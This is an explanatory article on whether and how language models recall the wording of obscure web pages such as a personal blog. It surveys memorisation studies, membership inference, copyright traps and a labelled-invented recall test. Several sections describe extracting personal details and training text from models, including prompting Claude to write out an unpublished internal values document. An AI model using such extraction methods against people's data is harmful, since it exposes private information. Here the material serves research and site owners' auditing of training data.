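A model can't recall a page published after its training cutoff, and different sources in its training data may have different cutoffs. Olmo 3's web pages run to 31 December 2024 and its academic PDFs to December 2024. Its mathematical web pages stop in September 2024, its papers from the preprint site arXiv in April 2023, and its copy of Wikipedia in March 2023. The teacher's post from March 2024 is early enough for the web collection. A Wikipedia article she wrote that day would be a year too late for the Wikipedia copy, but it could still enter the training data through Common Crawl.

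You can't infer a model's training cutoff from its release date. The report on Olmo 3 appeared about a year after the model's web data ended, so a post from the summer of 2025 could predate the report by several months and still be absent from the training data.

Posts published shortly before the cutoff are also less likely to enter the training data. CCBot had almost ten years to find a page from 2015 before Dolma 3's web data ended, but only a few weeks to find one from November 2024. Other sites also had little time to quote or copy the newer page. If the teacher's post became popular in 2025 and hundreds of sites reprinted it, none of those copies could help Olmo 3 recall it.

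## How often rarely copied and personal web pages are recalled

The best available evidence on how much of the radio post's wording a model could recall, if the post was in its training data, comes from Barmina and colleagues. They could search the training collections of their three base models and count the copies of each passage. Comma has 7 billion parameters and was trained on Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed English text. DFM Decoder is Comma after further training on a mixture of one-third Common Pile and two-thirds Dynaword, a Danish collection. Olmo 3, the larger model, was trained on Dolma 3.

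### Passages that occur once

In their test with 50-token document openings, the researchers used 1,000 random documents from each collection and had the model continue each one ten times, with some randomness. This table shows how often the next 50 tokens were exactly right, with the number of documents in brackets:

| Copies of the passage | Comma, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Dynaword | Olmo 3, Dolma 3 |
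| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.9% (938) | 0.8% (938) | 0.6% (941) | 0.2% (86) |
| 2 to 9 | 1.1% (36) | 0.6% (36) | 4.4% (57) | 0.9% (703) |
| 10 or more | 48.5% (26) | 45.0% (26) | 100% (2) | 2.8% (211) |

On Common Pile, a passage with at least ten copies was over 50 times as likely to be recalled as a passage with only one. Only 26 documents had that many copies, so the figures of 45 and 48.5 per cent are rough, but chance can't explain a gap this large. Those 26 documents accounted for about 60 per cent of Comma's correct continuations.

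Repeated attempts help less than one might expect. When Comma got a passage right at all, it did so in about seven of its ten attempts on average. Even with ten attempts per passage, it recalled single-copy passages from at most 18 of the 938 documents.

These low rates may still overestimate recall of text that appears only once in training. Comma's developers trained it on 2 trillion tokens from a collection of 464 billion, so each passage was used about four times on average. A passage with only one exact copy in the collection can also have many near-copies.

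Olmo 3 went through its training mixture no more than once, so it is a better guide to how often an ordinary web page is recalled. Its rate for single-copy passages was 0.2 per cent, or about two correct continuations out of 860, and both could have come from the same document. The rate of 0.9 per cent for passages with two to nine copies is based on much more data. Many of those passages probably had several copies because Ai2 repeated the pages that its quality classifier ranked highly.

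Olmo 3 recalled only 2.8 per cent of passages with ten or more copies, although it is more than four times the size of Comma. The difference in the size of their training data may explain much of this. Comma was trained on each copy in Common Pile about four times, and ten copies made up roughly 12 times as large a share of its training as ten copies did of Olmo 3's. The ten-or-more group also has no upper limit, so the Common Pile passages in it may have had far more copies than the Dolma 3 passages. The table doesn't separate these explanations.

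Measuring the probability that a model would produce a passage, instead of checking its finished outputs, reveals somewhat more stored text, but still not much. Cooper and colleagues measured this for OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia, with a threshold that only about one unseen passage in 1,000 would pass. About 2.7 per cent of the training passages passed. The rate would probably be lower for a typical blog, which other sites copy much less often than Wikipedia.

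### What models write without a quotation

Few people who ask about a blog can quote its first 50 tokens, so the results for other kinds of prompt matter too. This table shows the share of outputs in which Barmina and colleagues found a run of at least 50 tokens from anywhere in the collection:

| Prompt | Comma, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Common Pile | DFM Decoder, Dynaword | Olmo 3, Dolma 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
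| None | 17.7% | 1.9% | 11.0% | 41.4% |
| One common word | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| An everyday sentence | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| An unseen sentence similar to the training data | 2.1% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 1.7% |
| The opening of a training document | 13.6% | 11.4% | 10.1% | 9.0% |

Ordinary sentences rarely led to long copied passages, even when the researchers chose sentences that closely resembled the training data. With no prompt, Olmo 3 copied a long run in 41.4 per cent of its outputs, but most of this was code. Of 100 matches the researchers inspected, 72 were coding exercises or other code. When they excluded everything that looked like code, the rate fell to 8.7 per cent, compared with 6.3 per cent for document openings. About half of Comma's long unprompted matches were licences and code. DFM Decoder scored low on Common Pile because it mostly wrote Danish without a prompt.

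Only 0.4 per cent of Olmo 3's unprompted outputs contained a long run that began with 50 tokens found just once in the collection. For Comma, the figure was 6.6 per cent, so rare text sometimes appears without anyone asking for it. That is a privacy concern, but someone who wants a particular page can't choose which text appears.

When models were given the opening of a document, 9 to 14 per cent of their outputs contained a long run of copied text, but only 1.0 to 2.2 per cent gave the true continuation. If a model replied to the opening of the radio post with a long exact quotation, the quotation would therefore more likely come from another document, such as a licence notice, than from the post.

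The researchers did not test prompts that name a page's title or author without quoting the page, which is how most people would ask about a blog. They also did not report results for blogs separately.

### Repeated site text and individual posts

A personal site usually contains some text that appears on every page and a lot that appears once. Suppose the teacher's blog has 300 posts, and every page shows the same 90-word biography and ends with the same 12-word slogan. She has also sent the biography to a radio club and two local history societies. She has published each post in only one place.

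The biography starts with about 300 copies, but text extraction and deduplication may remove most of them. Dolma 3 also removes repeated passages, but the slogan is too short to count as one. If the extraction program keeps the slogan, the model could be trained on it once for every post in the training data.

A model could therefore learn her slogan better than her biography, and her biography better than any of her posts. But completing the slogan would be poor evidence of recall, because its twelve words are only about 16 tokens, and models sometimes complete passages nearly that short by guessing.

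Now suppose that she writes a second post, about how to discharge old capacitors safely, and that 40 hobby sites quote one paragraph of 100 tokens from it. Nobody quotes the radio post. If both posts are in the training data and behave like the passages that Barmina and colleagues tested, the chances of recalling 50 tokens are:

| Text to recall | Copies | At Comma's rate | At Olmo 3's rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
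| Part of the radio post | 1 | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| The second half of the quoted paragraph | 41 | 48.5% | 2.8% |
| Another part of the capacitor post | 1 | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The 1,000-token radio post has 19 blocks of 50 tokens after the first. If a tester supplied the real text before each block, the model would get an average of 0.17 blocks right at Comma's rate and 0.04 at Olmo 3's, so the tester would recover nothing from most posts like this.

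A model is much more likely to recall the quoted paragraph, but the copies on the hobby sites don't improve its recall of the rest of the capacitor post. The model could even learn the paragraph from those sites without training on the blog.

These estimates are probably too high. The rates come from base models, and chat models may reproduce less. They also come from the openings of documents, where Xu and colleagues found recall strongest.

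### Email addresses and phone numbers

Some studies report much higher rates for personal details. The 2020 study that extracted digits of pi from GPT-2 also recovered personal information. A string counted as "k-eidetic memorized" if the model could produce it and it appeared in at most k training examples, so k = 1 covers text found in only one document.

In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) tested the Pythia models on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet) from the Pile. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each detail and checked whether greedy decoding completed it exactly. The model with 6.9 billion parameters completed 13.6 per cent of the details, and the one with 160 million completed 2.7 per cent. The larger model completed 19.6 per cent of the email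 addresses but only 3 to 5 per cent of the phone numbers.

The rate of 13.6 per cent is about 15 times Comma's rate for single-copy passages, but the two tests aren't comparable. An email address is much shorter than 50 tokens, so the model needs fewer correct predictions in a row. The sample also wasn't limited to details that appear only once, and an organisation's address can appear on every page of its site.

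An email address can be easy to guess, too. If a page names Anna Lindqvist and gives her employer's web address, a model that has never seen her email address could still try "anna.lindqvist" at that domain.

In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much such clues matter. They tested three multilingual models in 32 languages, prompting them with the 100 tokens before each email address or phone number in the training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, reproduced 1.08 per cent of the email addresses and 0.23 per cent of the phone numbers.

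For each detail, the researchers also calculated the share of its characters that appeared as a matching string in the prompt. The overlap averaged 90 per cent for email addresses the model got right and 50 per cent for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 85 and 18 per cent. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two. The model recovered almost none of the email addresses with an overlap below 50 per cent. When prompts gave the person's name and other details but not the original text, it recovered at most 0.06 per cent of the email addresses.

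Luo and colleagues conclude that guessing from clues explains reported leaks better than memorisation does. That is probably right for most of their own matches, but a model may also have memorised an address it could have guessed, and their method leaves out such cases. Pythia and the multilingual models also had different training data, so guessing may account for only part of the gap between the two studies.

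This suggests that, for a personal site, an address made from the owner's name is a poor test of recall. A correct phone number would be much stronger evidence, unless the prompt contains a similar number.

### A random string that models can recite

BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes a unique string of hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) in its files. Developers were supposed to find this "canary string" and remove those files from their training data, so that models would not learn the test answers. The string is long and random, so a model could not reproduce it by guessing.

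Several models can nevertheless write out the string. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* lists GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The string contains 32 random hexadecimal digits, which allow about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so a model that gets it right without a search tool is almost certainly recalling it. Google has confirmed that it doesn't filter by canary string and uses other methods to remove benchmark questions.

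General knowledge wouldn't help a model predict this meaningless string, but the string is widely copied. It is supposed to appear in every BIG-bench task, other benchmarks have built it into their own strings, and blog posts about AI testing include it. Its recall shows that models can store meaningless text if it has enough copies, but not that they would store a random string from one blog post.

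Models recall the files that contain the canary string less reliably than the string itself. jmason.ie's *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) quotes a test of 19 benchmark tasks in which GPT-4's base model perfectly recalled large portions of code for only four. The string is like the slogan on the teacher's blog, and each task's code is like one of her posts. Four out of 19 is still far more than we should expect for blog posts, perhaps because programmers often copy public code.

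### The guidelines that Claude could recite

A model can learn text that isn't on the web. In late 2025, Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to write out a document of about 14,000 tokens that described the values Anthropic wanted the model to have. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) reports that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was real and that the company had trained Claude on it. Askell wrote that the extracted versions weren't always completely accurate, but that "most are pretty faithful to the underlying document."

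Anthropic had not published the document, so Claude could not have learned it from copies on other sites. Anthropic used it in supervised learning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen examples. How often Claude saw the text is not public, but Anthropic may have used it many times, probably late in training. The *Hubble* experiments found that models retain text best when they see it late in training.

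It's hard to check how much of the document Claude recalled. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a version of more than 35,000 tokens in January 2026. Askell had said in December that Anthropic was still revising the text, so the difference in length between the extracted and released versions could come from later additions as well as from passages missing from the extraction. Her confirmation is the main evidence that the extraction was accurate.

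The case shows that a model can recite a long document that was never on the public web if its developer chooses to train on it, but no developer has a reason to do this with the radio post.

### Knowing about a site without its wording

*FictionalQA* (2025), a study of how models acquire facts, notes that they very often learn a document's facts and style without memorising any of its wording. For example, a model might know that a teacher repairs old radios and be able to imitate her writing. It could then produce a convincing post that she never published.

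*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* describes how models' answers about USTC Hackergame, an obscure student-run computer security contest in China, improved over two years. The contest's challenges have unusual titles. In May 2024, GPT-4o recalled that the contest existed but made up the titles. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly listed 19 titles from the 2023 contest. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 could name challenges from several years. Naming a challenge requires recalling exact wording, but each title is only a few words long, and the contest has an official public archive.

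The same study tested whether models could recall a little-known computer scientist's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not answer reliably for researchers with 10 to 50 citations. Among researchers with similar citation totals, models tended to recognise those whose work had a broad impact and often failed to recognise those whose citations were spread over many minor papers.

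A model is more likely to recall facts about someone whom other people have discussed than about someone who has published a lot but drawn little response, and this probably applies to bloggers too. Sharing a name with a better-known person makes recall harder. The study dropped 59 of its 345 questions about researchers because another researcher with at least 100 citations had exactly the same name, which made the questions ambiguous.

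In the study's hardest group of questions, half of which were about researchers, models typically answered about 8 per cent correctly, and the best scored 22 to 28 per cent. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses. But a low score doesn't always mean a model lacks the facts, because newer models may decline to answer when unsure.

### Facts that are stored but not recalled

Researchers have often blamed models' errors about obscure subjects on limited storage. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models answer more questions about rare facts, and Mallen and colleagues found that models are unreliable on less popular subjects unless they can look up the answer. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested whether models have instead stored the fact but fail to recall it when asked a plain question.

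One study tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, the study gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words, and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. A fact counted as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task.

Next, they removed the article and asked four questions about the same fact. Two followed the order of the original text and two reversed it, for example by asking which band first played at a particular club instead of where the band first played. The model counted as knowing the fact only if it answered all four correctly more than half the time.

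The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. But without extra reasoning, they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. The problem was much worse for facts from less popular pages, as these results for Gemini 3 Pro show:

| Wikipedia pages | Facts stored | Stored facts recalled directly | Stored facts recalled with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
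| Most viewed 20% | 99.5% | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Least viewed 20% | 94.5% | 63.3% | 83.4% |

The gap between popular and little-known facts was 5 percentage points for storage and 21 points for direct recall. The models also did worse on reversed questions, except when they could choose from several answers. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9 per cent of stored facts when the question followed the original order and 74 per cent when it was reversed. So it often recognised a stored connection that it could not produce.

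The models could have worked out some answers from the surrounding article, though the researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess. A more serious limit is that even an unpopular Wikipedia page has many more copies than a typical blog post, so the 94.5 per cent figure is weak evidence of how many of the teacher's facts a model would store. Among smaller models, Gemma 3 failed to store 85 per cent of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23 per cent at 27 billion.

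Still, the study explains how a model could learn something from the radio post and yet fail a question about it. Suppose the post says that the grandfather bought the radio in Leeds. A model might complete that sentence correctly when given the paragraphs before it, but be unable to answer "Where did the teacher's grandfather buy his radio?" If it did answer "Leeds", it would have recalled the fact rather than the wording of her sentence.

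### What extra reasoning changes

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. This helps with mathematics, but Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that it helps even with questions that need only a single fact. It can bring out correct answers that the model would otherwise almost never give. One reason is that related facts written during the reasoning can act as cues for the answer.

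Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning helped most where direct recall was weakest. By reasoning, models designed for it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. For facts the test had classed as not stored, the recovery rate was at most about 20 per cent. The models may have worked these out from other knowledge, or the test may have wrongly classed them as not stored.

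*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models answered general-knowledge questions better when explicitly told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics or code. Further training could also improve their recall.

Reasoning seems to stop helping models when the subject is very obscure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compared 30 models with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised scores by an average of 2.3 percentage points, mostly on questions of medium difficulty, but didn't help on the hardest ones. Some models did worse with reasoning, largely because they declined to answer more often.

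None of these studies tested whether reasoning helps a model recall a page's wording. It might help if the model could first produce the opening of a text and continue from there, as GPT-2 did with the short passages in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. But reasoning can't recover sentences that the model didn't store during training.

Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues found that when a model invents facts while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. A model that knows little about the teacher might first invent the detail that she taught physics, then use it to make up a post by her about electronics lessons.

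## What a successful or failed recall test shows

A site owner who tests a model usually wants to know whether its developer trained it on her pages. A long exact match is strong evidence that the developer did. A failure shows very little, because models rarely recall ordinary posts from their training data.

### What a long match proves

If the retired teacher gives a model the first paragraph of her radio post and it writes the next 60 words exactly, luck is not a plausible explanation. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, compare the true continuation with every other text that could reasonably have come next. If all of these are about equally likely, the chance that a model would hit on the true one without having trained on it is roughly

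number of prompts tried ÷ number of plausible continuations

Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" doesn't show that a model recalls a particular text, because there is only one plausible continuation. A blog post could continue in many ways. If there were just two equally likely choices for each of the next 60 words, there would be about 10¹⁸ possible continuations, and the chance of a lucky match in a thousand prompts would be about one in 10¹⁵. Real continuations aren't equally likely, so this calculation is only a guide, but it explains why testers look for matches that are both long and unusual.

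The match shows that the wording was in the training data, but the developer may have got it from somewhere other than the original post. The teacher could have sent the post to a club newsletter, or a forum user could have pasted it into a discussion.

Publishing a text also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. A model that had not trained on any part of the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability than "Leo Osborne", because it would have trained on reviews, news stories and fan pages that use the name. For the same reason, a model's correct summary of a book is weak evidence that it trained on the book, although some authors have cited such summaries in lawsuits against OpenAI.

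### Completing text that researchers had removed

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested whether a model can complete a passage only if its training data contained an exact copy. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then gave it the first 25 tokens of every document. For about 152,000 passages, it wrote the next 25 tokens exactly. The researchers then deleted every exact copy of those 50-token passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of them.

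Near-copies explain much of this. The genealogy site HouseOfNames, for example, uses the same questions on every surname's page: where the family came from, and what its crest and coat of arms look like. A model trained on the Ragsdale page can complete the McSweeney page by changing the name. The researchers randomly chose a few passages that the new model could still complete, and found near-copies of every one.

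A much stricter filter then deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the passages. This removed almost a third of the training data, and a model trained on the rest completed only about 1 per cent of the passages. Most of these were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment with a different model, also describes many of the completed passages as licences and other boilerplate.

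A model can complete a passage without having trained on that exact passage, but in every case Liu and colleagues found, it had similar text or a simple pattern to work from. Matches with a blog's standard page text are therefore almost worthless as evidence that the model trained on that blog. Thousands of blogs end their posts with a line giving the author, the category and an invitation to comment, so a model only has to fill in the teacher's name. The 40 per cent figure is for matches of 25 tokens, or about 19 words, and is no reason to doubt a 60-word match with an anecdote about her grandfather.

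A model can learn to complete a text from damaged copies alone. In one experiment, researchers took recent texts of about 250 tokens, made as many as 2,000 versions of each with many of the tokens replaced at random, and trained existing models further on those versions. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could then write out one of the original texts, although every copy it was trained on had half of the tokens replaced. Someone would have to prepare such data deliberately, so this is unlikely to explain a match with a personal blog.

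### Four explanations for a failure

If the model does not continue the radio post correctly, there are four possible reasons, and each calls for a different check:

| Explanation | What would point to it |
| --- | --- |
| The post was never in the training data | The post is newer than the cutoff, or a search of the complete training data does not find it |
| The model trained on the post but did not store its wording | The search finds the post, but the base model gives its wording no higher a probability than that of similar new posts, whatever the prompt |
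| The model stored the wording, but the prompt did not bring it out | A longer quotation, a different starting point or extra context produces the text |
| The chat model or a filter withheld the text | The base version of the same model completes it, or the product blocks the answer |

Testers usually cannot tell the first two explanations apart, because commercial developers rarely give them access to training data or their models' probabilities. A failed test does not prove that a text was missing from the training data. The Apertus models, for example, could not recall book passages that their developers had deliberately added to it.

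If a post has only one copy, a failed recall test hardly changes the probability that it was in the training data. Suppose the radio post had a one in three chance of being in the training data, and the model recalls such posts as often as Comma recalled single-copy passages in ten attempts, at most 18 out of 938. A failed test would then lower the chance that the post was in the training data only from 33.3 to 32.9 per cent. A failure would be much stronger evidence of absence for a text that models usually recall after training on it.

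Poor cues are the easiest explanation for a failed test to investigate, since the owner only has to try other prompts. Satvaty and colleagues found that some passages could be extracted only when another document preceded the prompt, so a failure with one prompt doesn't rule out a poor cue. Withholding is harder to detect when the model doesn't openly refuse. *ParaPO* (2025), for example, describes further training that makes models less likely to reproduce training text word for word.

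Asking the model whether it knows the post cannot replace these checks. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compares how often 14 models reported an answer on the tip of the tongue with how often their behaviour suggested knowledge they could not produce. Reports per model ranged from 4 for Gemma 3 27B to 1,468 for Mistral 7B, while the behavioural counts ranged only from 132 to 521. The number of reports depended mostly on model family.

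### Why membership inference rarely settles it

A model may show statistical signs of having trained on a text it can't recite. Researchers look for these signs with membership inference, usually by checking whether the model predicts the text better than expected. They rate such methods by AUC, the chance that a text from the training data gets a higher score than one from outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

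Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested one of the strongest known membership inference methods. It compares the model being tested with many similar models, some trained on the text and some not. The researchers trained over 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. When they trained models in the usual way, with one pass through the data, the AUC never reached 0.7, and for the largest model it was only 0.553.

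Of the 1,000 texts that the method most confidently identified as training data for one model, only 713 actually were. None of those 713 was practical to extract, since even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. A model can therefore show signs of having been trained on a text even when extracting that text is impractical.

The 71 per cent success rate is also too optimistic for a blog post, because half of the texts in the experiment were training data. A top score therefore multiplied the odds that a text was training data by about 2.5 (713 ÷ 287). A distinct web text had roughly a 5 per cent chance of entering Olmo 3's training mixture. If a top score were equally informative there, it would raise that chance to about 12 per cent, and a one-in-three chance to 55 per cent, neither of which would convince a sceptic.

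Newer methods and larger models have done little to change this. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the best averaged 0.68. On ordinary web pages, the more effective methods averaged only 0.62, although each page appeared about nine times in the training data. Going from 13 to 32 billion parameters hardly helped. According to *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), detection is hard because a model sees a single document too few times and the rest of the data contains a lot of similar text.

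A more basic problem is that nobody can tell how often a method would wrongly conclude that a particular commercial model was trained on a text. Zhang and colleagues explain that to find out, a tester would have to retrain the model without the post and check whether the post still got a suspicious score. Testers often use newer texts for comparison instead, but these differ in subject and mention later events. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching the two groups of texts carefully, the AUC of one method rose by 0.29 on mathematical web pages, and that of another fell by 0.31.

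### Planting a trap before training

An owner can make detection easier by adding text to her site that exists nowhere else. Mapmakers used to do this with fictitious streets. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, inserted computer-written passages into books and included those books in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The model went through the data twice. This table shows the AUC of their best method for telling planted passages from similar ones that they had kept out:

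| Length of the trap | 1 copy | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 tokens | 0.490 | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.510 | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.550 | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

A 50-token passage was barely detectable after 100 copies. Passages with unusual wording were easier to detect. Among the longest and most repeated passages, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable to 0.8 for the least. A larger model might need fewer copies, but this experiment suggests that an ordinary sentence on one page would leave no usable trace.

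A thousand copies of a 100-token trap come to about 75,000 words, the length of a novel. The teacher could hide them in the code of her pages, where readers would not see them. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a crawler like Common Crawl's would collect text hidden this way. Deduplication might still remove most of the copies, so Shilov and colleagues suggest making each copy slightly different.

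A random number makes a recall test easier to interpret. Suppose a website owner picks a nine-digit number at random, puts it on pages across her site, and later compares the probabilities a model gives to all billion possible numbers. If the model had not learned from her site, her number would have a one-in-a-billion chance of ranking first, because nothing else could have favoured it. Zhang and colleagues consider this kind of test sound, unlike ordinary membership inference. It works only if the number was online before the developer collected the data and the model remembers it.

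### When a model makes up the missing text

A chat model that can't recall a text may write a convincing substitute. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title, and all three titles were plausible but wrong.

The researchers trace such answers to both stages of training. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a base model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in its training data appear only once, they predict the model will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Chat training could teach the model to say when it doesn't know, but most tests of AI models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". Developers who train models to score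 well on these tests therefore encourage guessing.

The argument probably also applies to the last paragraph of a little-known post, which, like a birthday, is impossible to work out. But a model can learn how posts about old radios tend to end, so the ending it invents will sound right.

The evidence is better for bibliographic references, which also have to be exact. According to *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), five models released in 2026 invented 35.3 per cent of the references they gave without web search. Only 31.8 per cent of the references were correct in every detail.

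Results on whether a model's stated confidence can expose such inventions conflict:

- *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) reports an average confidence of 0.91 for invented citations and 0.95 for correct answers, which is too small a gap to separate them.
- *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that four families of open models were more confident about fabrications than about correct answers.
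- Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, got much better results on 100 trivia questions. A correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 95 per cent of the time. For claims in biographies, the gap was modest.

None of these studies tested word-for-word quotations. A personal post is more like an obscure legal citation than a widely repeated trivia answer, so a model's stated confidence of 95 per cent in a quotation from such a post deserves little weight. Repeating the question is also an unreliable check. In the trivia test, one model made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three extra attempts.

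### A worked test of one blog

The following test and its results are invented. The teacher wants to know whether a chat model with a training cutoff of December 2024 can recall her blog. She uses the developer's programming interface, where she can leave web search off and keep a record of every request.

Before she starts, she chooses 40 older posts: the radio post, the capacitor post and 38 others drawn at random. As controls, she adds 40 posts on similar subjects that she published in 2025 and 2026. She asks the model to continue each post from the 400th token, giving it the preceding 50, 200 or 400 tokens. The longest prompt therefore includes the post's opening, where recall tends to be strongest. She runs each prompt 20 times and collects 4,800 answers.

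A program finds the longest run of consecutive words that each answer shares with the rest of the post. She decides in advance to investigate any run of at least 38 words, or about 50 tokens. For each post, she keeps the best of the 20 attempts:

| Prompt | Older posts: median run | Older posts with 38 words or more | Newer posts: median run | Newer posts with 38 words or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
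| 50 tokens | 5 words | 1 | 5 words | 0 |
| 200 tokens | 6 words | 2 | 6 words | 1 |
| 400 tokens | 6 words | 3 | 6 words | 1 |

The medians are the same for both groups, so runs of five or six words are no evidence of recall.

The long match in a newer post is a quotation the teacher took from an old radio manual, much like the quotations Cooper and colleagues found in their control books. She therefore searches the web for the three long matches in her older posts. One is also a quotation from the manual, and another is the paragraph about capacitors that 40 hobby sites have copied.

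The third match is 44 words about her grandfather's workshop, and she can find it only on her blog. The model wrote it in 6 of 20 attempts with the 400-token prompt and in none with the 50-token prompt. This is strong evidence that the wording was in the training data, although the source could have been a copy that has since disappeared. It also shows that the short prompt failed because it was a poor cue. The difference between one such match among the older posts and none among the newer ones is too small to support any conclusion about the rest of the blog.

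For the radio post, the longest matching run was six words with every prompt. If the model had at least a 14 per cent chance of writing the correct passage from a given prompt, 20 attempts would have had about a 95 per cent chance or better of producing it at least once. To rule out a 1 per cent chance with the same confidence, she would need about 300 attempts. The model never refused, and longer prompts made no difference, so withholding and poor cues are less likely explanations, but she can't exclude them.

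The main remaining explanations are that the post was not in the training data or that the model did not store its wording. More prompts won't show which is right. If the developer had published the training data, she could search it for a distinctive sentence from the post, such as the one comparing the radio's hum to a beehive.
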